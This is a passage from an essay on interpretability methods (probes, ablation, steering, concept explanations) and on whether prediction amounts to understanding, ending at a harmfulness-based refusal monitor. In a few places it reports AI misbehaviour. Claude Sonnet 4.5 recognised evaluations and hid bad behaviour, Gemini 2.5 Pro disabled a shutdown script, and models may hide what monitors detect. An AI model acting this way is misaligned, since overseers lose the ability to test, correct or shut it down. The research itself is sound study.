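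For 48 of the squares, switching off the neurons cut the probability of the move to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the matching positions, compared with 0.8% of the other positions. This roughly tenfold difference is good evidence that the rules describe something real. But in most of the matching positions the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Singh and colleagues also chose the vocabulary of the rules, including "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each square, so a neuron that tracked something outside that vocabulary would have seemed to have no rule.

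Being able to read the board from a model's activations doesn't guarantee that the model plays well either. Cao and colleagues found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. They also describe work by Vafa and colleagues on the version that Li's team trained on championship games. That version may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, which a model that relied only on the board would not do. If researchers replace a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it goes on to produce are invalid.

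### Control tasks and floors

Researchers who study language models have no set of rules to check against, so they rely on more general tests. The control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measures how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. It assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be 7 wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

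Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe and a small neural network both scored about 97% on the real tags, but on random tags the linear probe scored about 71% and the neural network about 93%. The neural network's accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

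A selective probe can still mislead if the label is easy to predict from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score a classifier gets from simple facts about the input without using the model at all. The range between the floor and the best possible score, or ceiling, is where a probe can show that the model has worked something out. The share of that range that a probe covers is:

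$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg's floor for Othello is the accuracy reached by knowing which player placed each disc and ignoring later flips. This correctly identifies the colour of the disc, or that the square is empty, for 80% of squares. The table compares floor and probe accuracies for four published claims.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
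|---|---|---|
| Colour of each square in Othello-GPT, with a linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Mine", "yours" or "empty", with a linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Whether a Spanish–English translation is correct, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A chat user's age, gender, education and economic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The linear colour probe does worse than predicting from who placed each disc, so *U* is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.3. The probe for ownership covers about 92% of the range, so the model's activations do reflect the flips. The probe for correct translations also does well, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help predict which Spanish translations are correct.

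The last row is harder to interpret. The conversations came from role-play in which the "user" was meant to reveal these attributes, so a classifier that counted words could do nearly as well as a probe. Garg points out that such a result can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. Even a probe that easily outperforms such a classifier shows only that the information is decodable.

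### Removing information

To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the property from the model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour, a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing. As a control for the damage that any deletion causes, they also measured the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

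They applied this to BERT, an older language model from Google that predicts the words in a text. With the words visible in its input, BERT got about 94% of them right. After the researchers removed information about basic parts of speech, it got about 62% right, while random deletions left it at about 90%. A probe could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with about 85% accuracy, but removing that information left BERT's accuracy at 94%, so it apparently didn't need the information to predict words.

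Removing one concept from a model's activations can also remove others that are correlated with it. Suppose that most of the harmful requests in a dataset are also rude. A probe for harm will then rely partly on rudeness, and deleting the probe's direction will delete some of both. If the model's refusals change, the researcher can't tell which of the two mattered. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a probe is likely to rely on correlated features even when the activations contain features that would predict the concept perfectly on their own, because training does not penalize the probe for using other features that help.

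The method can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. Linear probes can barely tell black from white in Othello-GPT, so with colour labels the procedure would stop almost at once and leave *m* and *t* intact. The model would still play legal moves, and the researcher might conclude that it doesn't use information about which player owns each disc. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the same procedure would find plenty to delete.

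### Adding a direction

The last and most direct of the three tests is to push the activations along a direction, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello discs and Zhao and colleagues did to separate harmfulness from refusal. Even a successful push doesn't prove that the direction is the one the model uses.

Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the direction is exactly the variable the model uses, because a different direction can have much the same effect. *MetaOthello* trained models on mixtures of games with different rules and fitted a separate probe for the board in each game. In one mixture, the probes for standard Othello and for a variant called DelFlank had only moderately similar directions, yet the standard Othello direction steered the model's moves in DelFlank about as well as DelFlank's own direction did.

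A more serious problem is that an edit may work through a pathway the model does not normally use. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used a model small enough to check by hand to show how this can happen. The version below adds requests for illustration, with *x* equal to 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The model sets two of its three activations, *h*₁ and *h*₃, to *x* and leaves the third, *h*₂, at 0. Its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, where 1 means refuse and −1 means answer.

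| Request | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (refuse) |
| Harmless | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (answer) |
| Harmless, after the edit | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (refuse) |

Normally, the model's decision depends on *h*₃ alone, because *h*₁ doesn't affect the output and *h*₂ is always 0. The direction (1, 1, 0) has no *h*₃ component. The edit replaces the harmless activations' component along this direction with that of the harmful activations, which adds 1 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The model now refuses, although *h*₃ still has the value for a harmless request.

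This direction passes every test so far. A probe that reads *h*₁ + *h*₂ separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, because the sum always equals *x*. Removing the direction makes the output 0 for every request, so the model can no longer tell the two kinds apart. Swapping values along the direction reverses the model's decision. The swap works because *h*₁ carries the information and *h*₂ can affect the output, although neither does both in normal use.

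Testing the activations one at a time would expose the mistake, because swapping *h*₃ alone reverses the decision, while swapping *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone has no effect. But a real network has thousands of activations, and nobody knows in advance how to divide them up. Makelov and colleagues reported finding directions of this kind in real language models. Researchers can reduce the risk by checking whether the parts of the network an edit affects are also active on ordinary inputs and vary with the concept there.

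This objection is fairly weak for Othello-GPT, because the evidence doesn't come only from edits. The attention heads separate one player's moves from the other's without any intervention, and many of the neurons that Singh and colleagues studied respond to patterns of "mine" and "yours" in ordinary games.

### How the labelled data shape the answer

Every test so far begins with a property someone has chosen. In Othello, researchers eventually found better labels because there were few alternatives to try. For images or language there are many more options, and two reasonable choices can give quite different accounts of the same model.

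In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the predictions of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had labelled objects and their parts. For each collection, they fitted a regression that predicted the network's choice of scene from the labelled objects.

| Scene the network predicts | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
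|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |

The network and the method were the same in both columns. An explanation can use only objects that somebody has labelled, and a regression will use whatever happens to correlate with the prediction in those particular photographs. Roads and toys presumably appear in the explanation more because of Pascal's pictures than because of how the network recognises a hockey arena.

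The problem also affected methods that look inside the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each collection to name 123 neurons by the objects that activated them most strongly. The two names were very different for 60 neurons, including one named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron's score for the name from the other collection was usually too low to count, so neurons that respond to several unrelated things probably don't explain most of these differences.

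They then trained probes for 32 concepts that appeared in both collections. Most probes worked well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Low similarity alone doesn't prove that the two directions would affect the network differently, as the Othello variants show, but it makes it hard to call either one the network's concept of a dog.

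Another reason to doubt such explanations is that they assume the network can recognise the concepts they cite, such as the toilet and shower used to explain how it recognises a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a standard network's features and found that most of the labelled concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. On a scale where higher means easier, bathrooms scored 43, toilets 40, showers 19 and bathtubs 11. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the scene, and choosing a collection that resembles the network's training data. These precautions would rule out some bad explanations, but an easily learned concept may still play no part in the prediction.

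### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Methods that discover their own concepts avoid the bias of a fixed list, but they need a different check, because there are no labels to compare them with. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference, ask whether the concepts in an explanation are enough to reproduce the model's output. For each class, such as "cat", these methods supply a few directions and a number for how much each one matters. Kumar and Ahuja multiply the amount of each concept in an image by its importance and add up the results:

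$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}$$

Here *p* is the amount of concept *k* for class *i*, α is the concept's importance, and *ŷ* is the score that the explanation implies for the class. The formula is simple because it represents what a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If a second neural network had to combine the concepts, the explanation could score well while the reader learned little.

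They then compare the explanation's scores with the model's in two ways. One is the average difference in the raw scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. Suppose the model gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", while the explanation implies 90% and 10%. The top class is "cat" in both cases, so earlier measures based only on the top class would show no error, but the probability error is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

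Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure, SURF, by starting with a perfect explanation, made from the model's own final weights, and degrading it in stages. A sound measure should show the error growing. They compared SURF with the measures from two earlier explanation methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP.

| Explanation | Error with SURF | Error with ICE's measure | Error with ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
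| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Same concepts, random importances | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so scrambling them doesn't change the score. ConceptSHAP's measure gives random concepts a much higher faithfulness score than perfect ones, probably because it trains a small neural network to combine the concepts, and that network can learn much of the prediction itself.

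Kumar and Ahuja also reject the common practice of deleting a concept and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Setting a concept to zero may not remove all of it, and may alter other concepts. The altered activations may also be unlike any the model normally produces, in which case its response is little evidence of how it handles real images. The same two concerns apply to amnesic probing.

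None of the seven methods evaluated with SURF was judged faithful. On a task with photographs of objects, SAEs had the lowest probability error, at 0.195. The next best method had 0.384 and the worst 0.932. The second-best method picked the same top class as the model 99.7% of the time, so an explanation can match nearly all of a model's decisions and still misstate the probabilities it assigns to the classes. When the task was to predict several attributes of a face, however, another method matched 97% of the attributes and SAEs matched 82%.

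Adding more concepts does not easily solve the problem. Each method had five concepts per class in the main comparison, and when Kumar and Ahuja raised the number, several methods barely improved or got worse. People also have trouble with long lists. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised about 72% of the concepts in an image when they had 8 to consider, but 57% when they had 32.

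SURF applies only to a network's final layer, where the model just computes weighted sums. A method could score perfectly by copying the final weights, as the perfect explanation in the test did, without showing how earlier layers produced the activations those weights combine.

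## What separates predicting behaviour from understanding mechanism?

Anyone with a neural network's weights can predict its output perfectly on every input by running a copy, apart from any randomness in how the network picks its words. But the copy is as hard to understand as the original, so running it doesn't explain why the network refuses one request and answers another.

In this debate, prediction means accuracy about a model's outputs on a stated range of inputs. Call the model *f*, the method of prediction *g* and the range of inputs *D*. The accuracy is the probability that the two agree on an input drawn from *D*:

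$$\text{accuracy} = P_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

The range has to be stated because the same method can do well on one range and badly on another, as the labels did in the example with 10,000 prompts.

Understanding a model means knowing which parts do what, well enough to predict the effects of changing them. Someone who understood a model's refusals might predict, before testing it, that removing a certain variable would make the model explain how to mix poisons but still refuse to write malware. Anyone with a copy of the model could also learn this by making the change and observing the result. But a network with billions of weights allows far more changes than anyone could try, and the result of one change is little help in predicting the result of the next.

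Neuroscientists have run into this problem with networks that predict brain activity. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues that such networks do not reduce a complex phenomenon to simpler principles, so researchers end up understanding neither the brain nor the model of it. In one project, researchers trained a transformer on recordings of neurons, then trained an SAE on the transformer to look for interpretable features.

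Researchers can also understand a mechanism without being able to predict much of a model's behaviour. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". They found 26 attention heads that together make the model prefer the name that appears only once. Suppose these heads make "Anna" 35 times as likely as "Tom". The model could then give the two names probabilities of 70% and 2%, or of 7% and 0.2%, in which case the most likely next word might be "his". Even a fully correct account of these heads could therefore fail to predict the next word.

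### What a probe for refusals can establish

Suppose a developer runs thousands of requests through a chat model, records the activations, and notes which requests the model refuses. A linear probe trained on these records will give weight to anything in the activations that correlates with refusal, whether or not it causes the model to refuse.

| What the probe reads | Example | What happens if someone changes it |
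|---|---|---|
| A cause of the refusal | A variable for harm that later layers act on | The model answers |
| Another effect of the same cause | A variable for a grave tone, which the harm variable also raises | The tone changes, but the model still refuses |
| A trace of the decision | A record of the choice to refuse that no later layer reads | Nothing |

A probe could predict every refusal in all three cases, so its success shows only that refusal can be decoded from the activations. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the reply.

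Often a prediction is enough. A company might use the probe to identify requests that its model is about to refuse and send them to a human agent instead. This works as long as the requests resemble the recorded ones and nobody changes the model. The probe is much less useful to a developer who wants the model to stop refusing questions about killing the lights. It may correctly predict those refusals without showing whether the word "kill" causes them, or what else would change if the developer removed the direction the probe reads.

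### Other fields that separate the two

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. On that view, an explanation has the same form as a prediction. The best-known counterexample, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole and its shadow. If the pole has height *h* and the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon, the length of the shadow is:

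$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Someone who knows either length can calculate the other with equal accuracy, but only the pole explains the shadow. Sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow to 5 metres, whereas shining a lamp on half of the shadow doesn't change the pole. A perfectly reliable inference can therefore run from effect to cause. Similarly, a probe can accurately identify a model's decision by reading a trace the decision left, even though the trace doesn't explain the decision.

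The flagpole leaves open whether the truest account at least predicts best. The statistician Galit Shmueli showed in "To Explain or to Predict?" (2010) that it may not. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is error from using the wrong kind of model, and variance is error from estimating the model from limited data. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict tries to make the total error small and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

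A false model can predict better than a correct one when data are limited. Suppose a treatment raises people's scores by 1 point, going without it lowers them by 1 point, and every score includes noise with a standard deviation of 10. If a researcher estimates the effect from 25 people, the correct model has no bias but a variance of 100/25 = 4, so its expected squared error is 100 + 4 = 104. A model that leaves out the treatment has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 101. With 400 people, the correct model's variance falls to 0.25 and it predicts better, with an expected squared error of 100.25. In interpretability, an account based on human labels might similarly predict better than a correct account of the model's own concept if researchers had measured that concept badly.

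Both examples assume that the world stays as it was when the data came in. The economist Robert Lucas was concerned with what happens when a government acts on a prediction. For years, data from several countries had shown that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Suppose the true relationship, in percentages, is:

$$\text{unemployment} = 5 - 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

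If people expect 2% inflation, unemployment might fall from 5% to 4% in years when inflation reaches 4%, and an economist could fit a line to the data and find a dependable pattern. If the government then raises inflation to 4% permanently, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%. Lucas argued in 1976 that economists could not use such patterns to judge a new policy, however well they had forecast under the old one, because the policy changes the behaviour behind the pattern. He accepted that the same models could forecast well in the short term. The critique also applies when a developer trains a model to lower a probe's score, because the training may break the link between what the probe measures and what the model does.

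Neuroscientists use decoding for practical purposes without settling how the brain works. In 2021, Willett and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of a paralysed man while he imagined writing by hand, and turned the signals into text at 90 characters a minute with about 94% accuracy. Their device needed reliable signals, but no theory of how the motor cortex produces handwriting. A 2016 experiment by Katz and colleagues shows why decoding can't supply such a theory on its own. Monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and activity in one brain area, LIP, closely followed their decisions. When the researchers temporarily silenced LIP, the monkeys judged about as well as before. When they silenced another area, MT, the monkeys did much worse. LIP may still normally play a part, since other areas may have taken over from it, but the experiment shows that the monkeys could make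 these decisions without an area whose activity predicted them.

### Centaur and the human mind

Psychologists have recently had the same argument about a language model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on text versions of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They trained it to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and the choices and outcomes so far.

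They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
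| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options, where a similar training task had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | No model available |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, and a score of 0.56 means 57%. For new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The large gap in the test with three options is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would score 1.10 there, so the specialised model had barely transferred to the new task.

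Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and say that someone still has to translate it into one. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, doubt that it is such a step, partly because Centaur behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. People can usually repeat about seven digits from memory. According to University of Edinburgh lecture slides on the dispute, Centaur could repeat lists of up to 64 without a mistake, and when it failed, it lost the whole list at once. More training data might fix these failures of prediction. Bowers and colleagues add that even a Centaur without them would not obviously teach psychologists anything, because successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation.

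Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked where Centaur's accurate predictions come from. They took the four tasks it predicted best and either removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J, or removed everything except the person's sequence of choices. Centaur did worse with each change than with the full text. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice or switch.

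The test with only the choices supports this best, because no description of the task remained. In the other two tests, the text still reported what each person had done and how many points they had received, from which a reader could work out much of the task. A model that ignores the instruction to choose J is ignoring something the participants never saw, which is sensible if its job is to predict them. People also do tend to repeat choices, so a model that uses this tendency can predict them well. But someone who wants to know how people learn which trees grow best in a garden, as in one of the four tasks, can't take Centaur's accuracy as a sign that it learns about trees in the same way.

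Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could have learned either pattern if the data had contained it. The trained model does rule out some behaviour by making definite predictions, but these come from its training data and not from any claim about how memory works. Orr and colleagues would call it a model of behaviour without cognition. Musslick (2025) is more welcoming and sees value in an opaque system that can stand in for human participants, although he warns that a model may predict choices one at a time and still fail to produce a plausible sequence of them on its own.

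Binz and colleagues also showed how an accurate predictor might help someone find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts of differing reliability had rated each one good or bad. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. In all the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, the researchers found that people had picked a product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, which scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and was still easy to understand.

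Even this simple model leaves the mechanism uncertain. If the average combines the scores that the two halves give to each product, the result is another weighted sum of the four ratings. An equal mix, for example, gives the experts weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two rules of thumb instead of weighing the ratings, but a person who trusted some experts more than others could make the same choices. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the order in which people look at the ratings, to tell these explanations apart.

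### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions in solar systems it had not seen.

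They then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor, even after it had trained on 1% of the true values. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they took five separate samples of the model's predicted forces and used software to search for a formula that fit each sample. The software returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered the correct law every time.

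The strange formulas shouldn't be taken for laws inside the network, because software of this kind returns a formula even for a messy set of errors. The five results show that the model had no single law it could carry over to a new task. This is less surprising given that the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, and a model could predict all of them from their shape, as Kepler did. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that how much past data a transformer can use affects which method it learns. With long sequences it learned a geometric model like Kepler's, and with short ones it learned a model based on forces, once the researchers had also built in general assumptions such as smoothness in space and time.

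Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled games, and checked whether it predicted the same label for different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.708. When they fine-tuned a model to predict the board itself, many of its wrong boards still allowed exactly the right legal moves. Its training had apparently taught it to group boards by the moves they allow.

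Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg edited Othello-GPT's record of the board and changed its moves, which tested how a finished network computes its next move. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network learns from further training. Their results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because a network can use the board for one task without relying on it when it learns the next. A researcher who says that a model "understands" Othello should therefore say whether they mean how it computes moves or what it learns from further training.

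### Working against measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team behind the harmful-intent experiment gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, picks a "proxy task" on today's models to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. In the team's view, researchers had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs without learning what a lower error was useful for.

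The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers built a direction representing the model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team takes this as proof that partial understanding can be enough.

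The result comes from an intervention, so it goes beyond prediction, but it is hard to interpret without knowing more about the mechanism. Google DeepMind reports that several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it resort to blackmail. Either those directions only suppressed talk about tests, or the direction that did produce bad behaviour also had some other effect. The team calls side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

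The proposal doesn't rule out understanding as a goal. One of its proxy tasks is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether other researchers can find it. Another is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. They could predict how changing the instructions would affect the model's behaviour without knowing anything about the parts of the network.

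*EIS II*, an earlier post about interpretability for engineers, makes a similar case with an invented story about an image classifier that labels Black people as gorillas, as one of Google's did in 2015. Alice identifies the neurons that seem responsible, but when someone edits the network based on her account, it starts to label gorillas as people. Bob notices that the training photographs include very few Black people, adds more, and mostly solves the problem. The story shows that a mechanism inside the network may not be the most useful thing to know. It doesn't show that prediction is enough, because Bob also knew a cause of the problem, in the data.

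### Aiming for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. Gao argues that some explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to tell apart from the outside. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims may give the same answers in every test as one that is waiting for a better moment to act on its own. He also argues that later models will probably differ greatly from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. He compares working without that knowledge to repairing software by switching settings on and off until the fault goes away.

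Gao also argues that ambitious work has ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanations imply and check whether the model still performs well. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to raise the standard over time. The circuit Wang and colleagues found had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out a large part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but only in new models that it trained to have few connections. He expects the technique to extend to existing models, but nobody has shown this yet.

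One commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. To be certain of an answer about one behaviour, a person would have to know the whole network, because any other part might interfere with that behaviour. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. If the ambitious programme settles for answers that are more reliable than other people's, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic one.

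Another commenter defended Gao with an argument close to Lucas's. Once developers start training or selecting models by an interpretability signal, they reward models that hide whatever the signal detects. This limits what pragmatic methods can achieve. Understanding the mechanism might raise that limit, because a developer who knows what went wrong can correct the cause instead of suppressing the signal. The commenter wanted both kinds of work to continue.

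### When will a result carry over?

Joshi and colleagues have a different complaint, that success on a proxy task doesn't show when the method will succeed elsewhere. They sort claims by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each kind of question needs stronger evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Question | Evidence about refusal | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
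| Does A go with B? | A probe predicts refusals from a layer | Whether that layer has any effect on them |
| Does changing A change B? | Changing the activations there changes how often the model refuses | Whether this is how refusal normally works, and whether it holds for new jailbreaks |
| For this input, would changing A have changed B? | For one prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

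Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they blame unsettled terminology more than faulty research.

In reply to the pragmatic proposal, they argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations for that success. They give the example of SAE probes failing on shifted data, which they think should have surprised nobody because the training data had not determined which features ought to carry over. They want researchers to ask which explanations the evidence still can't distinguish.

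Joshi and colleagues are right that a good score doesn't show when a method will fail. The DeepMind team's answer is to keep testing on new kinds of data and to look for ways the proxy could mislead. That may be enough for a company whose monitor will receive inputs that are easy to sample. The causal approach offers more when the important cases haven't happened yet or are too rare to collect. It identifies the assumption that success depends on, such as that harm and rudeness vary separately in the training requests, so a developer can check it. But someone has to think of rudeness first. The mathematical guarantees apply only when the data vary in the right ways, and nobody knows which ways those are for a concept that people haven't yet identified.

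## Does knowing the model's concepts predict its behaviour better?

The commenter who defended "schmarmful intent" wanted researchers to judge interpretability tools by how well they predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses, rather than the dataset's labels. That test needs prompts on which the label and the reply disagree, as in the example with 10,000 prompts, because the label already predicts the reply on all the others. Zhao and colleagues collected such prompts, both harmful requests that their models answered and harmless ones that the models refused.

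### Harmfulness and refusal in three chat models

When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's words, Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B refused fewer harmful requests. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%, Qwen2's from 98% to 81% and Llama 2's from 100% to 85%. This suggested that the models form part of the decision to refuse at the formatting tokens, after processing the request. The researchers therefore took their harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and their refusal direction from the last token of the whole input.

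In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and the activations of answered requests averaged −0.14.

Both directions came from labelled data, mostly from harmful requests that the models refused and harmless ones that they answered, so the labels alone could not have separated harmfulness from refusal. The researchers separated them by reading the activations in two different places. This is a good reason to study how a model processes a request, but not a reason to use unsupervised methods such as SAEs.

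Low similarity between directions from different tokens is weak evidence, since activations at different tokens differ in many ways. The reply-inversion task provides better evidence. The researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, using both harmful and harmless requests, with "Certainly" and "No" as the two possible answers.

| Request | Direction of the push | Usual effect on the answer |
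|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

The refusal direction seems to make the model produce words of refusal, whatever question those words answer. But some of the contrast with the harmfulness direction may come from where Zhao and colleagues applied each one. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. They partly addressed this in a further test on Qwen2 and Llama 3, in which they took directions from several token positions and applied all of them to the request alone. The direction from the last token of the request changed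 the answer most often.

The models may not have a single concept of harm either. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm, whereas the refusal direction for these requests had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. The researchers then pushed harmful requests from this category away from harmfulness. They could get the model to answer "No" every time with the category's own direction, but only 52% of the time with the average of all the categories and 32% with the direction for political campaigning.

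Pushing harmless requests towards harmfulness made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, but it worked much less well on the other two models, so the harmfulness variable contributes to refusal but doesn't fully determine it. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset) can also break the connection between harmfulness and refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. Those scores would therefore have predicted refusals less accurately after fine-tuning.

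### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a monitor called Latent Guard. At each layer, it compares the request's activations *h* with the average for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones:

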